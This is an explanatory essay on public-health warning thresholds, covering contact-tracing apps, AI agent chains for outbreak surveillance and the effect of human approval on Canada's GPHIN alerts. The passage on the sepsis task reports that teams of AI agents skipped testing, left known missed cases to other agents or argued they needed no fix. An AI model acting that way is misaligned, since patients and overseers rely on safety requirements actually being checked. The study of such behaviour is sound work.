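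On 2 August, the government also changed how the app chose contacts, but kept the risk threshold the same. When someone without symptoms tested positive, the app had been alerting people who had met them in the previous five days. *NHS COVID-19 app updated to notify fewer contacts to isolate*, the official announcement, says the app would now go back only two days, because earlier meetings were less likely to have happened near the peak of infectiousness.

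The app estimated transmission risk well. *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2023) compared risk scores with later test results for alerts sent between April 2021 and February 2022. The probability of transmission during each half-hour of exposure rose almost exactly in proportion to the app's score. Even so, only 240,000 of the 7 million alerts, or 3.4%, were followed by a reported positive test. Many recipients did not test or report the result, so the true share infected was higher, at roughly 7% to 10% if the app missed infections at the same rate as official case counts did. Most people who stayed at home after an alert were therefore not infected.

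The alerts still prevented a great deal of illness. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, estimated the effect over the app's first year by multiplying five quantities:

- the number of alerts
- the share of recipients who were infected
- how much of their infectious period remained before they would have found out some other way
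- how far they reduced risky contacts
- how many later infections each of them would have started

The app averted an estimated 1 million cases (plausible range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). It sent 7 million alerts that year, or about 7 for each case averted and 730 for each death averted. These are model estimates, and the reduction in contacts is largely an assumption. Christophe Fraser, one of the researchers, also led the app's scientific advisers.

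In July 2021 the app sent more alerts for each case it averted. The government said the app averted over 50,000 cases and 1,600 hospital admissions in the first three weeks of the month, assuming that 60% of people complied. The BBC's figures imply that the app sent about 1.8 million alerts in the three weeks to 21 July, or roughly 37 for each case averted. The comparison is rough because the two estimates may count later infections differently.

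The harm from each infection had also fallen. Kendall and colleagues used a fatality rate of 1.9% for cases in the Alpha wave of the previous winter and 0.2% for the Delta wave that summer. A lower L raises the threshold for action. If C is 1 and L is 50, an alert is worthwhile when the chance of infection is above 2%. If L falls to 5, the chance has to be above 17%. These values are invented, but they show how the same risk score could justify an alert in January but not in July.

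The argument for automation is strong here too. Human contact tracers reached fewer contacts per case when case numbers were high, while the app could handle the volume and usually sent alerts within four hours. In the week of the record, tracers failed to reach 14% of the infected people referred to them, the highest share since the previous October.

### When people stop responding

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after receiving too many. The Mirror's *Scientist behind NHS Covid app begs people not to delete it* cited a July 2021 poll in which one in five of the app's users had turned off contact tracing and one in ten had deleted the app. The BBC's technology correspondent saw no sign of mass deletions in the official data at the end of July, but a decline had begun. Kendall and colleagues found that the number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell from 13.9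 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September. They thought the alerts and the bad press might be responsible. People may also have had less use for the app because venues in England no longer had to record visitors' details.

Baseman, Revere and colleagues (*Public health communications and alert fatigue*, 2013) measured alert fatigue among doctors, pharmacists and other clinicians in King County, Washington. They sent each participant a public health message every few months and phoned 5 to 10 days later to ask what it had been about. The odds of remembering correctly fell by 41% for each additional message a week from the local health department. At that rate, a 60% chance of remembering would fall to 47%. However, the researchers did not control how many other messages participants received, their own messages were not emergency alerts, and they tested memory rather than whether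 anyone acted on the messages.

If alert fatigue leads half of all recipients, infected or not, to ignore an alert, its harm (C) and its benefit (L) both halve, so the action threshold, C/(C + L), stays the same. But a false alert also leads people to ignore later real ones, and C should include the resulting harm. An operator who leaves that out will set the threshold too low and send too many alerts.

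### One model, one mistake

Suppose each of 1,000 districts has its own adviser, who gives wrong advice in 5% of weeks, independently of the others. About 50 districts get wrong advice each week, and the number is nearly always between 36 and 64. If all the districts instead use one model that is wrong everywhere in 5% of weeks, the average is still 50, but all 1,000 districts get wrong advice in about one week in 20, and none do in the other weeks.

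Simultaneous errors usually do more damage than isolated ones because people and institutions rely on one another for help when something fails. A district with a false alarm can borrow vaccine or nurses from its neighbours, but not if they have all had the same false alarm. The districts also won't discover the mistake by comparing notes, since they have all received the same advice.

Advising many people at once can have a similar effect even when the software works correctly. A pub can cover for one absent worker, but it may have to close if four are absent on the same day. In July 2021, the cost of each alert, C, therefore depended on how many colleagues had also received one, and it was highest when the app was sending the most alerts.

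The app had also erred in the opposite direction. At launch, its developers added infectiousness to the risk calculation and should have lowered the alert threshold from 900 to 180 to match. They did not lower it, according to a government blog post, *How the NHS COVID-19 app is making the most of cutting-edge...* (2020). The app, which had up to 19 million downloads, used the wrong threshold for five weeks. *NHS contact tracing app can be a success if linked to testing* (Ripley, 2020) cites a Sunday Times report that the app failed to alert thousands of people who should have isolated.

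A shared model is also easier to fix than 1,000 separate ones. An update on 29 October 2020 improved the distance estimates and set the threshold at 120. Kendall and colleagues report that alerts per positive case rose 2.9-fold and the estimated effect on infections rose 2.4- to 2.8-fold.

In Canada, a default value caused the same error for thousands of travellers. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) describes a fault in the app that travellers used to submit their vaccination details. From 28 June 2022, if people with Apple devices saved the form partway through and returned to it later, the app did not determine whether they were exempt from quarantine. The exemption field kept its default value, "false", so the app automatically told them to quarantine and warned of fines of up to $5,000. About 10,200 fully vaccinated,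 exempt travellers received these instructions. Border officers had seen their correct exempt status, but on a separate system that did not control the messages.

When the software could not produce a result, it ordered quarantine by default. This was in effect a decision about C and L that treated a needless order as nearly harmless.

### Advice that people can reverse

C is smaller if people can undo an action soon after new information arrives. Suppose each day of needless isolation adds 1 to C, and L is 90. If isolation always lasts 10 days, C is 10 and the threshold is 10%. If a negative test releases people after two days, C is 2 and the threshold falls to about 2%. The operator can then give advice on weaker evidence, as long as the test is reliable enough to keep L about the same.

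England made a change of this kind on 16 August 2021, when it began advising fully vaccinated contacts to take a laboratory test instead of isolating. In the earlier example, a tenfold fall in L raised the threshold from 2% to 17%. If the new advice is also a tenth as burdensome, the threshold returns to 2%. With less burdensome advice, the government could justify continuing to alert people whose risk no longer warranted 10 days at home.

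Ferretti and colleagues proposed milder "amber" alerts, with a test in place of quarantine, for people with exposures of intermediate length. In their illustration, this cut social and economic costs by 30% to 50% for about the same effect on the epidemic. Raising the threshold would also have helped. Half of all recorded exposures lasted less than about 40 minutes, but 82% of the transmissions that the app detected came from exposures of more than an hour. Limiting alerts to those longer exposures would have spared more than half of the recipients an alert. The researchers needed millions of test results to work this out, so the app's designers could not have known it at launch. The researchers think such an analysis could be ready within weeks of a new pathogen's emergence.

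Yang, Shan and colleagues suggest a similar division for AI agents that monitor outbreaks, with an "advisory" for unlikely but serious threats and an "action alert" when confidence is high. Under the rule, an advisory should call only for steps that impose little burden, such as a doctor asking patients about contact with poultry, because its threshold is low.

Mistaken advice can be reversed only if the correction arrives before people have finished following it. Canada's border agency identified the ArriveCAN fault on 14 July 2022, released a corrected version by 20 July and had the public health agency e-mail the affected travellers on 26 July. Quarantine lasted 14 days, so anyone who received the instruction on 28 June and obeyed it had finished two days before the agency identified the fault.

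## AI agents that turn signals into recommendations

The NHS Covid-19 app and ArriveCAN each applied fixed rules to one kind of data. An AI agent is a more flexible system, built on a language model, that plans steps, calls tools such as databases or simulations, and acts on the results. An agent that finds a rise in searches for "fever" can check whether pharmacy sales have risen too, even if nobody programmed that check.

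Researchers have begun to design chains of AI agents that turn online signals into recommended measures. The faults of population proxies can enter at the first step, and later steps won't necessarily remove them.

### From a cluster of posts to closed poultry markets

Yang, Shan and colleagues propose four agents that pass a case from one to the next. They illustrate the idea with an invented outbreak of a virus that has jumped from poultry to people.

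| Agent | What it does in the example | Where a threshold applies | Required human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Finds a cluster of social media posts about "severe cough" and "poultry die-off" in one province, and a spike of unidentified viral RNA in the local wastewater | The cluster has to be statistically significant | None |
| Risk evaluation | Looks up immunity to influenza and the number of free intensive-care beds, then simulates the spread | The result has to be bad enough to count as "high risk" | None |
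| Early warning | Drafts an "action alert" for the local disease control centre and an "advisory" for community health workers | A combined risk score has to cross set levels | Someone verifies the drafts |
| Decision support | Ranks three measures: closing live poultry markets in the district, moving antiviral drugs from a neighbouring province, and screening for fever at transport hubs | None stated | Officials decide whether to act |

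The posts, a behavioural proxy, enter at the first step. By the fourth step, they have been turned into a "high risk" rating, based on a simulation in which each case could infect more than 2.5 other people within a week. That figure looks far more certain than it is. Nobody in the example has identified the virus, so nobody can know whether, or how easily, it spreads between people. The simulation therefore rests on an assumption about transmission, and looking up immunity to influenza assumes that the virus is a kind of flu.

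Yang, Shan and colleagues call human approval a legal and safety requirement before anyone acts on a recommendation. However, the surveillance agent determines which cases people review, because it alerts experts only when several indicators agree. Experts might never be alerted to an outbreak that produced a single weak signal.

They have not built or tested the chain. The five studies they list as evidence for AI surveillance cover parts of the work, such as finding symptoms in tweets or combining wastewater data with clinic reports, and one is purely theoretical.

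Testing such a chain on past outbreaks would also be harder than testing GFT. Google could hold out a flu season when it fitted GFT's equation, but a language model's training text probably includes accounts of every well-known outbreak, so its "forecast" of the 2009 pandemic could just be repeated from those accounts. Yang, Shan and colleagues therefore recommend shadow testing, in which the agents run on live data alongside the existing system without sending out alerts. This test is much fairer but slow, since a serious outbreak may not occur for years.

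### Agents that query official sources

In *ARIES*, Wattamwar and Akwafuo (2026) describe a system they built that uses no behavioural proxy. A manager agent divides a user's question among three other agents. One searches PubMed, a database of medical research. Another queries CDC WONDER, which holds US statistics on deaths and diseases, and the third retrieves WHO's Disease Outbreak News. The manager checks their answers for contradictions, such as a low WHO risk rating alongside a rise in deaths in CDC's data, and then writes a briefing.

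ARIES uses official sources, which avoids most of the problems caused by news coverage and changing search habits, but these sources are slow. The Korean staff who scanned open reports found some events well before WHO posted them. ARIES also works only when someone asks it a question. It could help an official assess a known threat, but it is unlikely to be the first to detect a new one.

The published test used one question, about the spread of the mpox strain clade Ib outside the regions where it is endemic. Wattamwar and Akwafuo ran it with four combinations of OpenAI models and compared the briefings' length and number of sources. The shortest had 323 words and 3 sources. The longest, which they judged the best, had 2,962 words and 20 sources.

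Wattamwar and Akwafuo did not measure accuracy, and the briefings differed in substance. The shortest mentioned "ongoing outbreaks in non-endemic areas", while the longest reported only limited documentation of sustained community transmission outside Africa. An official could reasonably respond differently to each. The shortest also had placeholder text instead of links in its list of sources. Wattamwar and Akwafuo conclude that ARIES is faster than people working manually and better at checking sources against each other, but they didn't compare it with a human analyst.

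*EpiGuard* (2026) describes a platform that combines features of both designs. A user names a disease and a region, as with ARIES, but another part of the platform continually collects data from many surveillance sources. The central agent retrieves a standard operating procedure for that disease and region, and chooses forecasting models that suit the available data. The written procedure should help a person check afterwards whether the agent skipped a step. The platform also accumulates experience from its cases. If that experience includes outcomes, the platform will need a record of how officials responded to each warning.

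### When several signals agree

Yang, Shan and colleagues rely mainly on agreement between signals to prevent false alarms. How well this works depends on how often a single news story affects all the signals.

Suppose a district has an outbreak in 1% of weeks. Searches, social media posts and sales of cold medicine each rise in 90% of the weeks with an outbreak and 5% of the weeks without one. Of 10,000 weeks, 100 have an outbreak and 9,900 do not.

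1. An alert based on searches alone is right in 90 weeks and wrong in 495, so 15% of alerts are real.
2. If all three signals have to rise and their errors are independent, the alert is right in about 73 weeks (100 × 0.9³) and wrong in about one (9,900 × 0.05³). About 98% of alerts are then real.
3. Now suppose that an alarming news story raises all three signals in 4% of the weeks without an outbreak. The alert is still right in 73 weeks, but it is wrong in 396, so only 16% of alerts are real.

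| Signals that have to rise | Effect of the news | Outbreaks caught | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | Any | 90% | 15% |
| Searches, posts and sales | None, errors are independent | 73% | 98% |
| Searches, posts and sales | Raises all three in 1% of weeks without an outbreak | 73% | 42% |
| Searches, posts and sales | Raises all three in 4% of weeks without an outbreak | 73% | 16% |
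| Searches and wastewater | Raises searches but not wastewater | 81% | 77% |

Each signal has a 5% false-alarm rate in every row, so testing the signals one at a time would not reveal the problem. The operator has to count how often the signals rise together when there is no outbreak. In the fourth row, requiring three signals catches fewer outbreaks than using searches alone, and the alerts are hardly more reliable.

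The last row assumes that wastewater is as accurate as the other signals but that its errors are unrelated to the news. Under that assumption, two signals of different kinds do much better than three that can be influenced by what people read.

During the Ebola scare of 2014, signals agreed without being independent. The United States had only four confirmed cases by the end of October, but there were millions of Ebola-related searches and tweets in the month after the first case, according to Towers, Afzal and colleagues (2015), in *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear*. *Assessing Ebola-related web search behaviour* found that worldwide searches for "Ebola" peaked with the news of that first American case, and were 76 times as numerous in October as in March, when the first reports came from Guinea.

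*Fear on the networks* examined more than 6.4 million tweets from March to November 2014, along with Facebook posts and Google searches. The three sources agreed, but partly because they reflected the same reports: most of the tweets were retweets from news agencies and official health organisations. An agent that checked American searches against American tweets that October would have found strong support for an epidemic in the United States when there was none.

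By this standard, the pairing in the poultry example is a good one, because a rumour can increase the number of posts but not the amount of viral RNA in wastewater. The RNA might still come from birds, in which case both signals would indicate an outbreak in poultry without showing whether any people were infected. Another example in the same paper combines posts about pneumonia, coronavirus RNA in wastewater, and searches for "fever" and "cough". The posts and searches may both come from people reading the same story, so an agent that treated the three signals as separate confirmations could overcount the evidence. Checking fever searches against pharmacy sales has the same weakness, since worried people also buy medicine.

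### How language models weigh conflicting sources

When sources disagree, an agent has to decide how much weight to give each one. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with six language models: Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. In each trial, the model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave estimates, then had to produce a single best estimate. The scenarios concerned a company's customers, an advertising campaign and public health.

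In the public-health scenario, a county health officer is about to brief local politicians on whether to recommend school closures. In one version, the officer, the state's hospital surveillance and the school nurses put the prevalence of a disease at 9%, 8.5% and 8%. A staff epidemiologist puts it at 2%, using a nowcast based on wastewater, emergency visits and test results. Pradhan and Goley measured the weight of this dissenting estimate as

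weight = (model's answer − average of the others) / (dissenting estimate − average of the others)

If the model answers 5.25%, the weight is (5.25 − 8.5)/(2 − 8.5), or 0.5, which is halfway between the epidemiologist and the rest.

The dissenter sometimes gave only a number and sometimes described a suitable method, with or without statistics. Some of the statistics could not be right. In the company scenario, for example, a survey of 2,400 accounts came with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, which would require about 8 million accounts.

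The models gave the dissenter much more weight for describing a suitable method, and more still for adding valid statistics. Across the three scenarios, impossible statistics added about 74% as much weight as valid ones, though they should have added none or counted against the dissenter. Technical jargon that didn't fit the problem had little effect, so the models responded to the type of method, but much less to whether the numbers made sense.

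In the public health scenario, the false statistic was a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, instead of 0.71. Averaged over all versions of the chat, the epidemiologist had more influence with the false figure than with the valid one in all six models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the epidemiologist's share of the total influence rose from 75% to 84%, compared with 25% under equal weighting. This is weaker evidence than the company scenario provides, because a correlation of 0.97 is very suspicious but not impossible, unlike that scenario's confidence interval. Pradhan and Goley argue that noise in both measurements limits the correlation to about 0.75, but they also cite published correlations of about 0.87.

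The models could usually find these two flaws when they were given a single claim to review. Five of the six identified the specific problem with the correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. All six found the impossible confidence interval at least 95% of the time. They rarely found the flaw in the advertising scenario, which required knowing how small a p-value that experiment could produce. Five models disclosed their written reasoning in the public-health chat, and it included doubts about the false correlation in only about 1% to 6% of trials.

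Telling the models to evaluate sources critically made almost no difference. Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical tests to apply, and concluded that it produced "blanket skepticism" rather than discernment. Their figures for three of the models, however, show some discernment. With the checklist, the weight Claude Opus 4.5 gave to impossible statistics fell by 0.39, and the weight it gave to valid ones fell by 0.18. For GPT-5.4, the reductions were 0.22 and 0.04. But the checklist reduced the other three models' trust only slightly, if at all, and in practice nobody would know in advance which flaw to list on it.

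These results matter for chains of agents because each agent's report becomes a source for the next. A decision agent that receives "R could exceed 2.5", with a description of the simulation behind it, is in much the same position as the models in the chat. It would be sensible to check each claim separately before any agent combines them, and to use ordinary software for the arithmetic where possible. A language model alone would be a poor filter, since all six models also criticised every valid claim when told to review it.

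The way a claim was presented mattered most when its source disagreed with all the others. In outbreak detection, that source may be the first to report a real outbreak, so an agent can't solve the problem by always siding with the majority.

### Agents that check less in teams

Dividing the work among agents can also change how carefully they do it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases the claim in its title on a comparison of the two across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates the reasons for this difference, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

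In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to compromise between the two goals.

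The study compared a single agent doing the whole job with a manager agent that divided the job among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

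The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases, but this also saved money, so the programs were not simply worse. Dividing the work had raised the threshold for treatment without anyone deciding to raise it.

Srinivasan and colleagues used another language model to search the agents' records for reasons why single agents did better than teams. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents noted the problem but left it to another agent, or argued that it didn't need fixing. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, and a statistical adjustment for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced it to 4. That suggests these behaviours explain most of the gap, but the researchers observed them rather than assigning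 them at random. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coding agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any other agent's work. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 percentage points over the ordinary team.

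Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with agents that monitor outbreaks, but the four agents in the poultry example have similarly narrow jobs. If the risk agent finds that most of the posts repeat one news story, it may leave this to the surveillance agent and run the simulation anyway. The results from the sepsis task suggest making one agent responsible for testing the whole chain from posts to recommendation, including on past weeks when the news was alarming but there was no outbreak.

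### What health agencies use

The systems that have been used in practice mostly find and sort signals. One of the largest is Health Sentinel, which India's National Centre for Disease Control has used since April 2022. Pant, Grandhe and colleagues (2025) report in *Health Sentinel* that the system processes about 375,000 news articles a day in 13 languages. Software discards irrelevant articles and translates the rest into English. A language model then extracts the disease, the place and the number of cases or deaths, and a final step groups reports of the same event. The centre's experts review the remaining events, about 150 a day, before anyone acts.

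By 2025, the system had identified more than 95,000 events, and the experts had shortlisted about 3,500 of them (3.7%) as potential outbreaks. Pant and colleagues attribute the low share partly to duplicates that the software failed to group and partly to outbreaks that were normal for the season or the place. The centre published 150% more events than in earlier years, when people did all the monitoring, and 96% of the events it published in 2024 came from Health Sentinel. These figures are good evidence that the software saves labour and widens coverage, but they don't show how many of the shortlisted events were real outbreaks.

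Human review matters here because the extracted details are unreliable. In a test on about 1,000 articles, the best language model found at least one event in 92% of the relevant articles, but its exact-match accuracy was only 61%. Grouping duplicates guards against counting one report several times, but the software compares only articles from the same day, so a story that newspapers repeat the next day can appear as a new event.

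*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which software ranks up to 5 million data points a day by how unusual they are, and reviewers at a national organisation work down the list. This avoids the need to keep resetting alert thresholds. In a three-month evaluation, reviewers worked 54 times as efficiently as with conventional alerts. However, because they start at the top of the list, they could miss an outbreak ranked far down.

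WHO's detection system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), scans public information and has had AI functions since its 2025 upgrade. More than 110 member states use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. WHO also planned to show a decision-support simulator at the October 2025 launch, but it was still a prototype, according to the WHO Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence's *Launch of EIOS v.2 and the Pandemic Simulator Prototype* (2025).

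Research has a similar imbalance. *Large Language Models at Population Scale*, by Tang, Wang and colleagues, surveys 192 papers on language models in public health from 2023 to early 2026. Of the 53 on surveillance, 37 mainly used the model to extract information from text. The survey presents both Health Sentinel and ARIES as signs of a move towards operational early warning, although Health Sentinel had run for years in a national agency, while the published test of ARIES covered a single question.

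There is even less evidence from practice outside outbreaks. In *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, Harrison (2026) screened 5,400 records for accounts of public health professionals using AI in settings relevant to high-income countries. Only eight reports qualified: three on chatbots, two on symptom checking, two on synthesising research and one on forecasting demand for services. Most did not evaluate effectiveness rigorously, and the results were mixed. Users found one chatbot helpful, but another was ineffective and risked damaging trust in the organisation that developed it. The review excluded outbreaks, so it provides no evidence on how well AI works in the systems described here. Its search also ended in July 2025, before ARIES, EpiGuard and the four-agent framework were published.

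## Whether a human should approve each warning

In India, experts review the events that Health Sentinel finds before anyone acts on them. In England and Wales, the NHS app told people to isolate without anyone approving the messages. The argument for having a person approve every warning has four premises:

1. Models based on population proxies fail in unfamiliar conditions.
2. Software cannot reliably tell when conditions are unfamiliar.
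3. A human reviewer can, using knowledge from outside the model.
4. The delay costs less than the errors that review prevents.

The argument needs all four. If the third is false, for example, review causes delay and prevents nothing.

### Whether software can detect a failing model

GFT's record supports the first premise, since the original model missed the first wave of a new virus in 2009. Better statistics have not fully fixed this problem. ARGO was far more accurate than GFT, but it adjusted only as new data arrived, and its estimate was too low for the week the pandemic began, when a warning about a new disease is most useful.

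GFT also failed in familiar conditions, beginning two years of high estimates in August 2011, when no new virus was spreading. An operator who called in reviewers only in unusual weeks would have missed the start of that error, but a routine comparison with CDC's figures would have exposed it. The error is a good reason to keep checking a model against reference data, but it doesn't mean a person must approve each warning.

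One objection to the second premise is that software can compare this week's inputs with past ones and flag anything outside the usual range. Google Flu Trends had spike detectors that did a version of this, but they missed the season-long surge of 2012–13, and drift can leave the inputs looking normal. Even a perfect detector would show only that the inputs had changed, and the cause could be illness, news coverage or a change in the search engine.

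The second premise is weaker for AI agents than it was for GFT, because an agent can look for the cause, for instance by checking wastewater results. It still partly applies, because the language models that Pradhan and Goley tested rarely expressed doubts about a false correlation while weighing sources.

### Four systems and one cluster in Wuhan

The third premise is about people, and December 2019 provides a rare comparison between them and software. Four systems picked up reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan within about a day of one another. The times for HealthMap and ProMED come from the Associated Press article *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans*, and the time for GPHIN comes from the Canadian radio station CJME. These times are in Eastern Time, 13 hours behind Wuhan.

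| System | What selected the report | First notice | Severity assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPHIN | Software, then an analyst | Analyst noted it at 10:30 p.m. on 30 December; daily report on 31 December | None, as GPHIN issued no alert |
| HealthMap | Software | Public alert at 11:12 p.m. on 30 December | 3 out of 5 |
| ProMED | Human editors | Public report about 30 minutes after HealthMap's | No score known, but the editor was reminded of SARS |
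| BlueDot, a Toronto company | Software | Message to customers on 31 December | Unknown |

HealthMap's public alert came first, but ProMED's deputy editor, Marjorie Pollack, had started work four hours earlier, after a contact e-mailed her a link to a Chinese post about a notice from Wuhan's health agency. ProMED took about four and a half hours to investigate the story and write it up. HealthMap's alert was a single line that mentioned seven people in critical condition, according to a Pulitzer Center account. ProMED's report was more detailed, and CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 31, 2019* (2019) listed it among its sources.

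The two also assessed the seriousness of the news differently. The reports reminded Pollack of the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people, while HealthMap's rating was in the middle of its scale. According to its map key, HealthMap uses its users' ratings of an alert or, if there are none, a score based on the importance of the disease and the volume of news. If the Wuhan rating came from that formula, a middling result would be expected, because an unidentified pneumonia has no established importance and few articles had appeared. The news component of such a score is lowest at the start of an outbreak, when a warning is most useful.

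This is good evidence that an experienced person can recognise a threat that a formula underrates. But it is one case, and in that case HealthMap's own researchers took days to recognise the importance of their alert, according to the Associated Press. Neither account reports how many other alerts HealthMap rated 3 that week or how often something harmless has reminded a ProMED editor of SARS, so we can't tell how often such judgements are right.

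The four systems were also not independent. The Associated Press notes that BlueDot and the Canadian government's system often use ProMED's reports, and that HealthMap helps run ProMED's website. All four depended on information from people in Wuhan. Li Wenliang, a doctor at a hospital there, had warned his former classmates about the virus earlier on 30 December.

### What reviewers miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it. Yang and colleagues warn that officials who do this could send resources to the wrong place because a model gave a wrong answer with high confidence. They also expect epidemiologists who rely on agents for years to get worse at reading raw data. They recommend using AI to sort signals in a way that keeps people mentally engaged, and holding regular drills without AI.

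These are arguments, and Yang and colleagues give no measurements of the bias. Reviewers in working systems do reject many warnings, including most of Health Sentinel's events and every case the Shanghai software flagged. But a high rejection rate is a poor test of automation bias, because most of those signals were weak. A better test would mix convincing false warnings with real ones and count how many of the false ones reviewers approved.

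Suppose an attentive reviewer stops 80% of false warnings. If bias leads the same reviewer to approve half of all warnings unread, the figure falls to 40%, although the agency can still say that a person approved every warning it issued. The rating of 3 may similarly have led HealthMap's researchers to look less closely, but a one-line alert also gave them little information to assess.

Reviewers can also err in the opposite direction. Someone who has seen only false flags for a year will be tempted to dismiss the next one. Shanghai's laboratory tests offer some protection against this, because staff don't have to rely on their impression of a flag.

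People can also misjudge unfamiliar conditions on their own. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021) examined five risk assessments of the new coronavirus that the Public Health Agency of Canada prepared between January and mid-March 2020. The first four rated its impact as low. The agency was still piloting the method, which assessed the risk at a single point in time and could not assess the likelihood of a pandemic. On 12 March, when Canada had 138 confirmed cases, senior provincial and territorial officials called for aggressive measures. The rating rose to high on 16 March, when Canada had 401 confirmed cases.

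The third premise is therefore true only of some reviewers. Reviewers are more helpful when they have a fact that the software lacks. Liu describes a reviewer at a hospital in Hangzhou who removed several patients from the syphilis reports. The patients had tested positive in screening before surgery, but a confirmed case requires positive results on two kinds of test. In Yichang, a clinic doctor used a phone to report a feverish patient with mosquito bites as a possible case of dengue or chikungunya. Disease control staff called the doctor and found that the patient had no rash or joint pain and had not left the city. A hospital later diagnosed flu.

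### What a delay costs

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the warning leads people to do. As before, C is the net loss from a needless action and L the net loss from a missed outbreak. Suppose a share p of warnings are real. A reviewer stops a share s of the false ones and, by mistake, a share m of the real ones. Delay adds a harm D to each real warning that gets through. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, review is worthwhile when

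(1 − p) × s × C > p × (m × L + (1 − m) × D)

The left side is the harm that review prevents per warning, and the right side is the harm it causes. The table uses invented values, with p at 20%, s at 80%, m at 5% and D at 5% of L.

| Action | C | L | Harm prevented | Harm caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing schools | 40 | 60 | 25.6 | 1.2 |
| Phoning a hospital | 1 | 99 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

With these values, a school closure should require a person's approval, but a phone call should not. Having the same reviewer approve phone calls would do more harm than good.

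The harm from a delay depends on how fast the disease is spreading. Canada's confirmed cases rose from 138 to 401 in four days, doubling about every 2.6 days, though more testing may explain part of the rise. At that rate, cases would grow by about 5% in the four and a half hours that ProMED took, by about 30% in a day, and to more than six times their original number in a week. A review that takes hours is usually acceptable, but one that takes days may not be.

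China's reporting system shows that review can be quick. Software in more than 50,000 medical institutions reads patients' records and prompts the doctor when a case may need reporting. The doctor confirms the diagnosis, and in the hospitals Liu describes, a second person checks it before the report goes to the disease control authorities. An official at the national disease control agency said in September 2026 that the average time from diagnosis to report had fallen from 5.2 hours to 3.7.

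This is a before-and-after figure from the agency that runs the system, so other changes may have contributed. Much of the saving probably came from reducing paperwork. A doctor in Tianjin told Liu that she used to fill in a paper card for each case, including the patient's address and workplace, on days when she might see 100 patients. The software now fills in most of the form, but doctors still make the diagnosis.

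### How Canada's alerts stopped

After managers took over approving alerts from GPHIN, the Canadian news-scanning network, their review delayed alerts and almost stopped the network from issuing them.

According to *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (Bloodworth, Breton and Gully, 2021), GPHIN's software collects about 7,000 articles a day and filters out half of them. Analysts, who together read nine languages, review the remaining 3,500 or so and decide what to put in a daily report and what deserves an alert. The daily report goes only to Canadian officials. According to the Auditor General's office, alerts went to 450 subscribers in Canada and 520 abroad.

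An alert does not commit anyone to act, so it is closer to the phone call in the earlier example than to the school closure. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Independent review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN)* defines alerts as links to articles that may merit further attention. The alert e-mail also includes a note on how far to trust the source.

The analysts used to approve alerts themselves. According to an internal government e-mail released by the House of Commons of Canada (2021), senior managers became uncomfortable because they did not know when alerts would go out or what they would contain. From autumn 2018, a vice-president had to approve each alert. The analysts opposed the change and turned their attention to the daily reports, which contained much of the same information.

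| Period | Alerts |
|---|---|
| 2009, mostly about the H1N1 pandemic | 887 |
| 2013, the year of an H7N9 bird flu outbreak | 198 |
| 2015 to 2018 | 21 to 61 a year |
| 2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 1 |

The first two figures come from a second CJME report and the rest from the Auditor General's office. The May 2019 alert was about an Ebola-like illness in Uganda, and the August 2020 alert was about a tick-borne virus in China. GPHIN issued no alert about the virus that causes Covid-19, although the agency's criteria called for one about any unusual event with the potential for serious impact or spread. Officials said the analysts had not proposed an alert, and that none was needed because other sources had already shared the news by the end of December.

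Managers never rejected a warning about Wuhan because no one sent them one. If people expect approval to be slow or unwelcome, they may stop proposing warnings, and the warnings they hold back won't appear in the record of approvals and refusals. According to openparliament.ca, a witness for the auditors told a parliamentary committee that the change seemed to have caused confusion about when to issue an alert.

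The link between the approval rule and the fall in alerts is strong but circumstantial, partly because the dates conflict. The Auditor General's office and the e-mail both date the change to 2018. But Milénio Stadium's *Canada’s pandemic warning system was understaffed and unready when COVID hit* reports that the review panel saw e-mails from early April 2019 describing the change as still pending. GPHIN issued no alerts in the first four months of 2019, although even its lowest recent annual total would work out to about seven over four months. Either managers applied the rule before they had settled its details, or something else had already reduced the alerts.

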